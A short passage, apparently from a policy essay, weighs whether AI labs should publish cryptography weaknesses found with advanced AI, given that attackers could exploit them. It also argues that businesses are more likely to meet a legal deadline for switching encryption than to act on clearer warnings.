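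Advanced AI could write much of the new software and find the devices that still use the old encryption, which would shorten the switch and let the companies publish sooner. But attackers could still use the published information, because it would reveal the same weaknesses that engineers need to repair.

Some owners will also read the warnings and do nothing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that the companies recommended a faster switch even though a sudden collapse of encryption seems unlikely. A business that delays after such a warning already knows about the risk, but it would have to pay for the switch now, while its customers would bear most of the harm from stolen data. It is therefore more likely to respond to a legal deadline than to a clearer explanation.
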